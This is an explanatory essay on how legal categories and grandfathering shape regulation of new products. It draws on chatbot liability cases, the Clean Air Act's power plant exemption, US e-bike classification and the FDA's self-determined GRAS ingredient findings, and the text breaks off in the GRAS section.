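# How Early Legal Categories and Existing Products Shape the Regulation of New AI Products

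## What a legal category decides, and how existing products gain from it

In law, classification is the decision that a thing belongs to a legal category, such as bicycle, drug, product or speech, and is therefore subject to that category's rules. New kinds of product are hard to classify because legislators wrote the existing categories with older things in mind. Sometimes a legislature settles the question by statute, or an agency by regulation. Often nobody settles it until someone gets hurt and sues, and a judge has to rule.

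U.S. courts are now classifying chatbots. If a chatbot is a product, a person it harms can sue the maker over a defective design, in most states without proving carelessness. If it is a service, the injured person usually has to prove that the provider was careless. If what it writes is speech, the First Amendment shields much of it from lawsuits and regulation. The labels can overlap. In the Garcia case, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the company Character.AI go ahead in 2025, applying the product label to the app's design but not to the ideas in its output.

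A product's legal category determines who has to show that it is safe or unsafe, whether they must do so before or after it goes on sale, which liability rule applies when it hurts someone, and which authority is in charge. Cars and aircraft differ on the first two. Under self-certification, an American carmaker can start selling a model once the company itself finds that it meets the federal standards. An aircraft maker must go through premarket review, in which the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve the design before sale and can refuse if the evidence is insufficient.

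The two basic liability rules are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, which economists test by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that lowers the risk of a $500,000 harm from 10 to 8 percent. A firm that skipped it would be negligent because the precaution prevents $10,000 in expected harm. If the precaution cost $12,000, skipping it would be reasonable and the victim would bear the loss. Under pure strict liability, the firm would pay for the harm in both cases. Strict product liability, which courts apply to goods, lies between the two rules because the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless.

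### How incumbents gain

An incumbent is a product or firm already on the market when lawmakers make a rule. The plainest advantage it can get is grandfathering, an exemption by date under which the rule applies only to what comes later. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to Jim Crow voting laws, which set high barriers to voting and then excused anyone whose grandparent had been an eligible voter. The practice is now common. Cities require sprinklers in new buildings but often not in old ones, and licensing boards raise the entry requirements for electricians or accountants without re-examining those who already practice.

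An existing product can also become the standard for judging new ones. Some laws, including the American law on medical devices, allow a new product onto the market if it is similar enough to one already lawfully sold. New products then have to be as safe as the older one, whether or not anyone ever tested the older one's safety.

The third advantage is influence over the definition, since only firms that exist during the drafting can send lawyers to the hearing. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a general theory on this sort of imbalance, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million consumers to five firms. Each consumer loses ten dollars, too little to make organizing worthwhile, while each firm gains $20 million. According to ProMarket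 (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that the small group of producers will win such contests.

People now call this the theory of regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The theory is easy to overstate, and a critical essay in ProMarket charges Stigler with doing so. "As a rule" is a large claim, and Stigler himself allowed that some regulation plainly burdens the industry under it. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. In this version, a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large, established firms, because they can afford its fixed costs and small firms can't. Peltzman's examples are the requirement that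 drug makers prove their drugs safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. The milder version is more useful for the history of classification because it doesn't require that an incumbent plotted anything. Showing capture in a particular case requires evidence of who asked for the rule.

### Old risks and new risks

Even where no company lobbied, new products tend to face the harder procedure. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, divided American safety law into two kinds. Under "standard setting", a firm can operate without permission until an agency issues a rule, and the agency needs evidence of harm to defend that rule in court. Under "screening", or premarket review, the firm needs approval first, and the agency can refuse because too little is known about the risk. Congress mostly used standards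 for old risks, such as burning coal, and screening for new ones, such as nuclear plants. It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen major new chemicals but only to set standards for those already in use. Congress reduced this imbalance in 2016 by requiring the agency to evaluate old chemicals too.

Two Supreme Court cases show how wide the gap could be. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had tried to screen substances that cause cancer in animals by requiring employers to prove that exposure was safe. In the 1980 benzene case, the Court ruled that OSHA first had to show a significant risk. A year later, in the cotton-dust case, the Court upheld a standard that by OSHA's own estimate would leave 15 percent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, because the statute required only what was "feasible" and anything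 stricter would have cost the industry too much. The Food and Drug Administration would be very unlikely to license a new food additive with a comparable risk.

Huber considered several explanations for why agencies regulate new products more strictly than old ones, among them that old risks are better understood and that people dread rare catastrophes more than common killers. He concluded that the reason was political, because the makers and customers of an old product complain when an agency bans it, while the people who would have benefited from a new product never find out what they missed. Premarket review also costs the maker money before the product has earned any. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker will not submit it for review, however safe it is. This favors products with large markets and firms that can spread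 the cost.

His description of the procedures is solid, since anyone can check it against the statutes. But whether the imbalance makes people less safe depends on what the new product replaces. *Redistributing Risk* (*Regulation*, 1985) uses power plants to argue for substitution, since a new plant displaces the output, and the risk, of older ones. This argument is persuasive for electricity, where the new plant serves much the same customers, but weaker for a product that attracts people who had been using nothing.

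In a made-up case, an old product kills 10 of every million users each year and is exempt from a required test because it was on sale before the law. A new product that does the same job would kill 4, but it never launches because the test costs more than the maker expects to earn. If a million people would have switched, the rule results in 6 more deaths a year, and nobody can identify which people the new product would have saved.

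Suppose instead that the new product causes 15 deaths per million users, not 4. The same rule now prevents 5 deaths a year. The test is meant to show which of the two products this is, since nobody knows beforehand. If the only alternatives were to admit the product untested or to keep it out, admitting it would save lives on average only if the chance that it was the safer one were above five in eleven, about 45 percent. Even the safer product would increase total deaths if fewer than 400,000 of its million users came from the old product and the rest had used nothing before.

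The exemption causes much of the trouble in this example. A limit of 8 deaths per million for both products would remove the old one from the market and let the new one in. Without its competitor, the new product might well earn enough to pay for the test.

### Why an early choice lasts

Path dependence is a process in which early steps narrow the later ones. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) bases the idea on increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next one more attractive than turning back. *Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway, 2001) describes two other forms. One comes from biology, where what a species can become depends on what it already is. The other comes from voting theory, where the order in which a group considers its options can decide which one wins.

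The most obvious mechanism in law is precedent. A judge who has to classify something new looks for the closest old case, and the next judge looks at that ruling. This lets people predict the consequences of what they do, but, as *The Path Dependence of the Law* observes, it also limits how far judges can adjust to new conditions. It may also stop them from noticing that conditions have changed, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little to explain.

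Money already spent on compliance also favors existing rules. Firms buy equipment to satisfy a rule, train people in it and build their record-keeping around it, and a new rule makes much of that worthless. Organized groups that benefit from a rule also help keep it in place. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) sets out Pierson's reasons for expecting politics to reinforce the status quo, one of which is that whoever holds political authority can use it to increase their own advantage. A firm that stays profitable because of an exemption has the means and the motive to defend it.

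Legal categories can still change. According to *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, the difficulty depends on how "embedded" a legal approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it. A definition that appears in one safety statute is easier to replace than one that is also used in tax, insurance and licensing rules.

Some old rules last because they work, and a legislature starting afresh would adopt them again. A rule's age is therefore not enough to show lock-in, which means that changing an early legal choice costs more than choosing differently at the start would have. Lock-in itself may be harmless. Changing the side of the road on which a country drives would now be enormously expensive, but few people mind. A claim that an early classification did damage needs a known defect and some sign that the cost of switching, or the people who would have borne that cost,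 kept the defect in place.

### The argument over grandfathering

The usual defense of grandfathering is that people built a factory or took training in good faith, relying on the law as it stood, so it seems unfair to change the rules afterward. Shavell offers a defense that does not depend on fairness. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the rules then required, and a better and cheaper one has since come out. A new factory should buy the better one, but the old factory perhaps should not, because it would have to pay for a second scrubber and would gain only the improvement over the first.

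Leaving the old device in place is best when *p*(old) × *h* is less than *c* + *p*(new) × *h*, where *h* is the harm an accident does, *p* is the probability of the accident with each device and *c* is the cost of the new one. Suppose the harm is again $500,000, and the risk is 10 percent with no device, 8 percent with the old one and 7 percent with the new one. The new device costs $9,000, no more than the old one did. Replacing an old device would reduce expected harm by only $5,000, less than the new one costs, but fitting the new one in a new factory would reduce it by $15,000. The best rule therefore requires the new device in new factories and exempts those that already have the old one.

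Judges may reach that result without using the word. Shavell argues that a court would probably not find a refinery negligent for keeping a five-year-old safety device when a slightly better one had just come out, but would find a new refinery negligent for installing the old model. So newcomers can face a stricter standard under the negligence rule too.

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, had attacked the whole practice two decades earlier. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is in many respects like any other business uncertainty, and that markets generally handle it better than government relief does. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, restates the argument with floods. If the government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, if investors expect an exemption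 whenever a product turns out to be harmful, they put too much money into products that may be harmful, whereas the prospect of a ban with no exemption makes them cautious before they invest. On this view, the appeal to reliance is circular, because people expect relief only where it is the custom, so a legislature can't use their expectations to decide which custom to adopt. Kaplow would even consider making the new rule retroactive where the hazard was there all along.

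Kaplow acknowledges that his argument depends on certain conditions. He mostly assumes that the reform is good, whereas relief from a bad reform can be a benefit. The argument also requires some way for people to spread the risk of legal change, but Masur and Nash conclude in the *New York University Law Review* that private insurers could not price that risk. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* objects more fundamentally that this literature wrongly treats a change in the law as the same kind of event as a flood.

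Shavell's answer is narrower, but it does more damage to Kaplow's conclusion where product regulation is concerned. That conclusion holds under strict liability, where a firm pays for whatever harm it still causes and can decide for itself whether new equipment is worth buying. Most safety law instead requires firms to meet a standard, and a standard without an exemption forces some of them to scrap equipment that was worth keeping. Shavell's argument for exemptions covers only lasting investments, not practices that a firm can change at will, such as how often it inspects a tank. The argument also weakens with time, as old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain. Shavell cites American power plants as an example of an exemption that lasted too long.

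### A measured case: power plants under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had the EPA set national emission limits for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required new coal boilers to have a scrubber to remove sulfur dioxide. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, according to Bialek and colleagues. Lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out within about thirty years, but over 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. An existing plant could lose its exemption from the new-plant rules by making a major modification, but for much of this period the EPA barely enforced that condition. Between 1988 and 2000, the utility Duke Energy rebuilt parts of aging boilers at several times what the whole units had originally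 cost. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for grave and lasting damage to public health.

Measuring the exemption's effect requires estimating what owners would have done without it. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modeled a boiler owner who decides each year whether to replace the boiler, add a scrubber or burn cleaner coal, knowing that replacement forfeits the exemption. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87 percent of them were exempt. In a simulation that removed the exemption that year, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions were 60 percent lower than with the exemption.

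In a second simulation, Heutel made the standard for new plants 10 percent stricter, and emissions fell by 10 percent over ten years. Critics of grandfathering often warn that such a change will backfire because owners will keep their dirty old plants. Owners did keep more of them, replacing about 40 fewer boilers with new coal units, but emissions still fell because the unbuilt units would have burned coal too. In the model, the exemption was very harmful, but a stricter rule for new plants still helped on balance. Heutel notes that some plants may have obtained exempt status by bargaining with regulators, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

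The later study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, including Revesz, 2025), uses a new dataset of state sulfur rules to compare real coal boilers that were exempt from New Source Review with boilers subject to it. The 2022 working paper version describes adjusting for differences such as age, size, location and type of owner, as well as for state limits and the price of emission permits. The published version estimates that exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added around 1,150 hours of operation a year. That implies annual retirement rates of roughly 1.6 percent with the exemption and 4 percent without it. If those rates held steady, half of a group of exempt boilers would still be running after 43 years, compared with 17 years for the others.

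The authors estimate that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. The working paper's estimate was up to $65 billion, with smaller effects on retirement and hours, so the damage estimate deserves far less confidence than the finding that exempt boilers stayed in service longer and ran more. The pattern also does not hold in every industry. An earlier study of commercial printing and paint manufacturing, which both Heutel and the working paper cite, found no significant effect of grandfathering on the age of plants. Bialek and colleagues found that exempt coal boilers had a smaller advantage where the state had imposed its own strict sulfur limits.

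## E-bikes: bicycles by law, not motor vehicles

An e-bike is a bicycle with an electric motor. On a pedal-assist model the motor runs only while the rider pedals, and on a throttle model it can move the bike by itself. Until 2002, American federal law treated pedal-assist models as bicycles and throttle models as motor vehicles. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household and recreational goods, oversaw pedal-assist models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards for cars and motorcycles, oversaw throttle models because the term "motor vehicle" covered anything "driven or drawn by mechanical power" and made mainly for public roads.

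Malcolm Currie, president of the California e-bike company Currie Technologies, wanted this changed. In a House debate printed in the Congressional Record (2001), Representative Howard Berman traced the bill to a meeting with Currie, who had argued that the vehicle rules were holding back the industry and that NHTSA should apply separate safety requirements to e-bikes. NHTSA agreed in principle but had little flexibility to do so. Currie had not originally asked for bicycle status, but later talks among members of Congress, both agencies, Currie and others in the industry led to the idea of moving throttle e-bikes to the CPSC. Both agencies supported the move.

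The bill spared e-bike makers from having to add brake lights, turn signals, automotive-grade headlights, mirrors and license plates. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, in its report *Low-Speed Electric Bicycles* (2001), strict enforcement of the vehicle rules would have required this equipment and added at least $200 to $300 to the retail price. The committee reasoned that a slow e-bike goes no faster than a reasonably athletic cyclist and that people use it like an ordinary bicycle. It held no hearing on the bill, and its report contains no injury figures.

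### What Congress wrote

*Public Law 107-319* (2002) made "low-speed electric bicycles" consumer products. To qualify, a vehicle needs two or three wheels, working pedals and a motor of less than 750 watts, about one horsepower. Its top speed on level pavement must be under 20 mph "when powered solely by such a motor" with a 170-pound rider. A qualifying vehicle is exempt from the federal safety standards for motor vehicles but must meet the CPSC's bicycle standard, which covers parts such as brakes, steering and tires.

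Neither agency approves vehicles before they go on sale, so e-bike makers didn't need permission under either category. The new category only changed which standard an e-bike had to meet. Unlike many new products, e-bikes got the lighter of two existing standards, because Congress compared them with bicycles rather than mopeds.

The speed limit applies only to the motor working alone, so a bike whose throttle cuts out at 19 mph can still qualify as a bicycle even if its motor helps a pedaling rider reach 28 mph. By the time the CPSC acknowledged this in 2024, the industry had already built a class of e-bikes that work this way.

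The law also has a preemption clause, which overrides any state requirement for low-speed electric bicycles that is "more stringent" than the federal requirements. The clause refers to the CPSC's bicycle standard, which covers how a bike is built, so a state that demanded turn signals or stronger brakes would be exceeding it. A state could still require a driver's license, even though federal law does not, because the standard doesn't cover licensing. The exemption from motor vehicle status is also narrow, since it applies only to federal safety standards and does not change state traffic codes.

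The Congressional Budget Office expected the clause to cost states very little, because the state laws it had reviewed mostly governed riding in traffic, not manufacturing. *Electric Bicycle Law Basics*, from the bicycle industry's trade group PeopleForBikes, likewise said that the 2002 law had no effect on state traffic codes. When New Jersey later proposed licenses for e-bike riders, the group instead emphasized that Congress had created a uniform national definition and had wanted to prevent differing state requirements. The clause's text fits the group's earlier reading better.

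### The three classes

Under the 2002 law, many e-bikes were bicycles for federal product regulation but possibly mopeds under state traffic law. Many state codes defined a bicycle as something moved only by human power. The nearest alternative category was written for vehicles with small gasoline engines and often carried licensing, registration and insurance requirements.

The Bicycle Product Suppliers Association, which later merged with PeopleForBikes, devised a three-class system for e-bikes that states could adopt. California enacted it first, in a 2015 law, AB 1096. In the *Model Electric Bicycle Law with Classes*, all three classes have working pedals and motors under 750 watts. They differ in how the motor works and when it cuts out.

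| Class | What the motor does | Motor cuts out at | Extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists only while the rider pedals | 20 mph | None |
| 2 | Can propel the bike by throttle alone | 20 mph | None |
| 3 | Assists only while the rider pedals | 28 mph | Rider at least 16, helmet, speedometer |

The model bill exempts riders of all three classes from driver's licenses, registration and insurance. It also lets them ride where bicycles can go, including bike lanes and shared paths. A town can ban Class 1 and Class 2 bikes from a path only after a public hearing and a finding that safety or another law requires it, but it can ban Class 3 bikes without either step. The maker labels each bike with its class, top assisted speed and wattage. The bill does not require anyone else to check the label before sale.

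PeopleForBikes openly said that it wanted e-bike riders to have the same access as other cyclists. It also complained that unclear laws confused buyers and retailers and held back the market. An e-bike is easier to sell if the buyer can ride it on bike paths without first visiting a motor vehicle office.

The bill had spread to 24 states by 2020 and 39 by early 2023, according to the trade group. Counts vary because states changed the template. Freshly Charged's *The Three-Class E-Bike System Is Fraying At The Edges* (2026) counted 36 states and the District of Columbia in early 2026. New York created its own Class 3, a throttle bike limited to 25 mph and allowed only in New York City. New Jersey was on the trade group's list, but its 2019 law adopted only Classes 1 and 2.

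The classes are part of federal transportation law but not federal product-safety law. As the Federal Highway Administration's *Electric Bicycles (E-bikes)* notes, Congress wrote them into a section of the transportation code on bicycle paths and walkways. The CPSC's chair, Alex Hoehn-Saric, told the trade publication Bicycle Retailer and Industry News (2023) that they were "not part of CPSC's statutes" and that the agency decided its jurisdiction over e-bikes case by case. Freshly Charged went too far in concluding from his statement that the federal government had never formally recognized the classes.

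This affected Class 3 e-bikes. In December 2022 a CPSC spokesperson said these bikes were under NHTSA's jurisdiction, and NHTSA said the two agencies were still discussing oversight. PeopleForBikes objected that the CPSC had accepted Class 3 bikes as bicycles about ten years earlier, and asked it to confirm this. Hoehn-Saric replied that the CPSC planned no regulatory action on the subject.

### Products at the edge of the definition

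In a state that follows the model bill, a 14-year-old can ride a Class 2 bike on a shared path without a license. With a somewhat faster throttle, the same bike could count as a moped or motorcycle. This sharp boundary gives makers a reason to make bikes as fast as they can while still having them classified as bicycles.

Some e-bikes combine features of different classes. GearJunkie describes bikes with a throttle that works up to 20 mph and pedal assistance up to 28 mph, which many brands sell as Class 3. The model bill does not allow a throttle in Class 3, so these bikes fall outside all three classes. They can still meet the federal definition if the motor stays under the limits for power and motor-only speed. The CPSC would then treat them as bicycles, even though state police might treat them as mopeds.

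Other bikes change category after the sale. Some come with a faster mode that owners can unlock, and owners can also buy kits that raise the top speed. New Jersey's 2019 law, which followed the model bill, had a rule against tampering, but the rule let people alter a bike's speed as long as they replaced the label. In comments to the CPSC, Marin County, California, asked for manufacturing rules to prevent such modifications. California amended its own definition in 2024 to exclude any vehicle that its maker intends to be modifiable beyond 20 mph on motor power alone or beyond 750 watts.

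The largest departures are electric motorcycles sold as e-bikes, which the industry calls e-motos. Some can exceed 60 mph, and some sellers add pedals to make them look like bicycles, according to a July letter to the CPSC from four Members of Congress (2026). NHTSA's authority covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, so a maker can try to avoid it by describing a machine as an off-road product. The CPSC can regulate off-road machines, but the four Members complain that it has never adopted a safety standard for e-motos.

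The letter also cites observations by the Mineta Transportation Institute at schools in California's Marin and San Mateo counties. Nearly 90 percent of the electric two-wheelers there appeared to be too fast or powerful to qualify as e-bikes under California law. The observers judged by appearance, and schools attract young riders, so the national share could be much lower. Even so, many of the machines people call e-bikes may not legally be e-bikes.

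### What the injury figures can show

The CPSC published the main national figures on e-bike injuries and deaths in *Electric Bicycles; Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), a request for comments on possible new safety rules. The agency estimates national injuries from the records of a probability sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments. Its estimate of e-bike injuries treated in emergency departments rose from 3,538 in 2017 to 24,335 in 2022. The agency also knew of 100 deaths over the same years, with none in 2017 and 41 in 2022. Most involved collisions with motor vehicles. Helmet use was recorded in only 16 cases, and 13 of those riders were not wearing one.

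Much of the increase in injuries must come from the growing number of e-bikes. According to the members' letter, injuries involving e-bikes and e-motos rose nearly tenfold between 2019 and 2022, while e-bike sales almost quadrupled. At face value, this would mean about two and a half times as many injuries per bike sold. But annual sales are a poor measure of exposure, since older bikes stay in use and the figures do not include miles ridden. The sales figure also leaves out some of the e-motos involved in the injuries counted.

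Local figures can show a steeper rise. Rady Children's Health in Orange County, California, treated one child after an e-bike crash in 2021 and more than 220 in 2025, according to the letter. The counts come from one provider, and a change in how staff record vehicles could account for part of the rise.

None of these figures separates legal e-bikes from faster machines. Hospital and police records depend on what riders, witnesses and emergency workers call the vehicle. If illegal machines were as common among injured riders nationwide as they were at the Marin and San Mateo schools, legal e-bikes would account for only about 2,400 of the 24,335 injuries in 2022. PeopleForBikes may be right that e-motos cause most of the incidents behind the public alarm, but the national data cannot confirm it.

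Apart from this question, the CPSC's preliminary view was that its 1974 bicycle standard, written for lighter bikes without motors, probably does not adequately address e-bike hazards, such as heavier loads on brakes and frames. The agency could not simply adopt European rules, because those cover only pedal-assist bikes whose motors cut out at 15.5 mph. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) and other consumer groups agreed that no existing standard adequately addressed the mechanical hazards.

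Congress gave the CPSC power to fix this in the 2002 law, which allows new requirements for low-speed electric bicycles as "necessary and appropriate". In 2003 the agency extended the bicycle standard to e-bikes and made no other changes. In their letter, the members complain that the agency has not substantively updated the e-bike standard since. In June 2026 the CPSC proposed a *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026), which would address fires in e-bikes and similar devices but not the mechanical problems.

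### States redraw the category

States have moved faster. Washington kept the three classes in 2026 but excluded any device that can exceed 20 mph on its motor alone. Illinois also kept them and added a category for machines faster than 28 mph, which require a license, title and insurance, as motorcycles do. A California bill, AB 1942, would have required license plates on Class 2 and Class 3 bikes, but it stalled in committee in May. Another, SB 1167, would define e-motos separately and leave ordinary e-bikes unregistered. North Carolina's legislature was considering the three classes for the first time.

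New Jersey went furthest. Its legislature took up a bill in November 2025 after a series of crashes, some of which killed e-bike riders. The first version would have abolished the e-bike category and treated every e-bike as a "motorized bicycle", according to the Senate Transportation Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 4834* (2025). The final text, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Substitute for Senate, No. 4834* (2026), restored a separate category for the slowest e-bikes. Governor Phil Murphy signed it on January 19, 2026.

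The requirements depend on the type of bike, as the New Jersey Motor Vehicle Commission's *E-bike and Moped Manual 2026* (2026) sets out:

| Type of e-bike | New Jersey category | License | Registration | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal assist up to 20 mph, no throttle (Class 1) | Low-speed electric bicycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Throttle, or pedal assist from 21 to 28 mph (Classes 2 and 3) | Motorized bicycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
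| Over 750 watts and faster than 28 mph | Electric motorized bicycle | Motorcycle license | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary driver's license is enough for the first two categories. Riders without one can get an e-bike license from age 15. The law also bans kits that turn a low-speed bike into a faster one and removes the provision that let people modify a bike and relabel it. It bans online sales of the fastest category for one year.

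The new requirements also apply to bikes people already owned. The legislature gave their owners six months to comply, until July 19, 2026, waived the fees for a year, and let those without a receipt swear to their ownership. It did not extend the requirements to standing electric scooters, so someone can ride a scooter at just under 19 mph without the license and registration needed to pedal a Class 1 bike at the same speed.

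PeopleForBikes, a trade group, has long opposed stretching the three classes to cover faster machines. In a one-page proposal, PeopleForBikes (2026) had instead asked New Jersey to regulate e-motos as motorcycles, prohibit deceptive marketing and close tampering loopholes. The Bicycle Coalition's *Governor Murphy Signs E-Bike Bill and Some Questions Answered* argues that restricting slow e-bikes will not make the streets safer. Other opponents said the burden would fall on commuters and delivery workers. Freshly Charged notes that PeopleForBikes has an interest in blaming e-motos, since this protects the bikes its members sell. But the school observations support the group's account, at least for teenagers in two counties.

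Supporters of plates and registration argue that they would make enforcement easier. A police officer cannot easily tell whether a passing bike is a Class 3 bike, a modified Class 2 bike or an e-moto with pedals. Assemblywoman Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the California plate bill because officers had no way to identify a rider who sped off. A plate solves that problem, but every lawful rider has to get one. Rules aimed at sellers would burden riders less, though they would do little about the machines already on the road.

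The early reports from New Jersey come mostly from people who want the law changed. The National Bicycle Dealers Association and a consulting firm estimated that about three dozen bike shops had closed by the end of September, with a loss of more than $23.3 million in retail revenue (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *NBDA calls for changes to NJ e-bike law*, 2026). Some of those shops might have closed anyway, but the losses could still be large because shops had bought their stock under the old rules. A bill to exempt certain riders from registration and insurance went to an Assembly committee on September 24 (LegiScan, *New Jersey A5542*, 2026).

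### Locked in, or being redrawn?

The state category is not locked in. New Jersey replaced its version about two months after legislators introduced the bill, despite opposition from the industry and cycling groups. Most of the other changes kept the three classes and adjusted the boundary around them, as one would expect from path dependence. Legislators may also have judged that the classes work well enough for the bikes they describe.

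The federal definition has lasted much longer, although its defects are well known. There is little evidence that lock-in explains this, though it could. The CPSC could have written a better mechanical standard at any time after 2002 without changing the definition, and there is no sign that the industry stopped it. PeopleForBikes asked the agency to make a battery standard mandatory and to settle the status of Class 3. The agency's inaction explains the old standard's survival at least as well as the cost of replacing it does.

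The definition would be harder to change because other laws now rely on it. The 750-watt limit appears in the model bill, in the state laws that copied it and in the federal transportation code. In their letter, the members ask the CPSC to update the definition and add classes. The agency can write classes into its own safety rules, but only Congress can change what counts as a low-speed electric bicycle under the 2002 law. Representative Dave Min, who signed the letter, has proposed the Safe SPEEDS Act, which would create a federal safety framework for e-bikes and e-motos.

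## Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

An e-bike counts as a bicycle partly by meeting numerical limits, such as 750 watts of motor power. In American food law, an ingredient counts as "generally recognized as safe" based on whether experts consider it safe, and the company that sells the ingredient can decide for itself whether they do.

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 defined "food additive" broadly, to cover almost any substance likely to become part of a food or affect its characteristics. A food containing an additive is illegal to sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the additive and issues a regulation allowing that use. But the definition excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for their intended use, so these don't need the FDA's approval. According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a 2025 article on food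 safety review, legislators debating the amendment talked about salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar.

The FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* describes two ways an ingredient can qualify for the exemption. One is common use in food before 1958, which requires a substantial history of consumption by a significant number of people. The other is "scientific procedures", which is open to any ingredient, however new, and requires as much evidence as an approval would.

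The first route, for ingredients used in food before 1958, resembles the grandfathering Congress used for old drugs, but it is weaker. It lets a company rely on experience instead of studies, but experts must still regard the ingredient as safe, and the exemption lapses if they change their minds. The second route, based on scientific evidence, is formally harder than getting approval because the company needs the same safety evidence and must also show that experts generally accept it. It is still easier in practice, because the company itself decides whether it has met the standard.

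### How a company makes the finding

Suppose a company wants to put 200 milligrams of a plant extract in each bottle of a soft drink. The company first specifies what the extract is, how it is made and which foods will contain it. Then it estimates how much people will consume. Someone who weighs 60 kilograms and drinks three bottles a day would get 600 milligrams, or 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If animals tolerated 1,000 milligrams per kilogram without harm, the margin of safety is 100, the usual minimum for food additives. The company is also supposed to account for related substances elsewhere in the diet.

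Next, someone has to judge whether experts would generally agree that this use is safe. That person can be a company employee or a consultant. Many companies instead hire a panel of experts, which the law doesn't require. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) explain in *Out of balance* that a panel can appear to represent the wider scientific community. If the employee, consultant or panel concludes that experts would agree, the company can start selling.

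After a company finds that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe, it may send the FDA a notice with its evidence. If the agency is satisfied, it replies that it has "no questions", which is an opinion and not an approval. If it isn't satisfied, it can reply that the notice doesn't provide a sufficient basis for the finding. A company that expects an unfavorable reply can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, and can still sell the ingredient afterward.

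The company can also skip the notice. The 1958 amendment requires approval for additives but sets no procedure for showing that a substance isn't an additive, and the FDA has interpreted it as letting companies decide without telling the agency. This is looser than self-certification for cars, where the government writes the standards and can find out which models are on the road.

Secrecy can also make the safety calculation wrong. Suppose a second company adds the same extract to a breakfast cereal without announcing it, and some people get another 600 milligrams a day from the cereal. Their margin of safety falls to 50, and neither company can know this.

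### From petitions to voluntary notices

At first the FDA published lists of GRAS substances, and manufacturers wrote to ask for its opinion on others. The sweetener cyclamate was on the list. In October 1969 the government moved to ban it, after rats fed a mixture containing cyclamate developed bladder tumors, and President Nixon ordered a review of the other GRAS substances. With the help of an outside committee, the FDA got through slightly more than 400 of them before it abandoned the review, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*

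In the 1970s the FDA also began accepting petitions to affirm an ingredient's GRAS status by regulation. Each petition required a public rulemaking. In 1997 the agency proposed replacing petitions with voluntary notices, which it accepted under a pilot program from 1998 until the final rule in 2016. The FDA explained in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (Final Rule)* that the slow petition process had discouraged companies from taking part. It gave up formal rulings in the hope of hearing about more ingredients. Companies could already approve their own ingredients without a petition before 1997, though critics often treat that year as the point at which the FDA began to allow it.

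The FDA finished the rule only after the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued over the delay. That group and several others, including the Environmental Defense Fund, then sued to overturn the rule, arguing that the FDA had unlawfully handed its job to the companies it regulates. In 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled for the agency, holding that the statute did not require the FDA to demand notice of every GRAS finding and that the agency could still challenge any of them. The ruling left open whether the FDA could make notices mandatory if it wanted to.

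### Who makes the findings

Neltner, Alger and colleagues (*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, 2013) sorted all 451 notices that companies sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012 by who had judged the ingredient safe. Matouskova and colleagues did the same for 403 notices from 2015 to 2020.

| Who made the finding | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant | 64.3% | 57% |
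| Employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% | 30% |
| Employee of a consulting firm | 13.3% | 13% |

None of the companies in the earlier study used a standing panel chosen by an independent third party. The same few people also filled many of the seats. Ten people held 433 of the 1,004 seats, and one person served on 128 of the 290 panels. In the later study, seven people held 46 percent of the seats.

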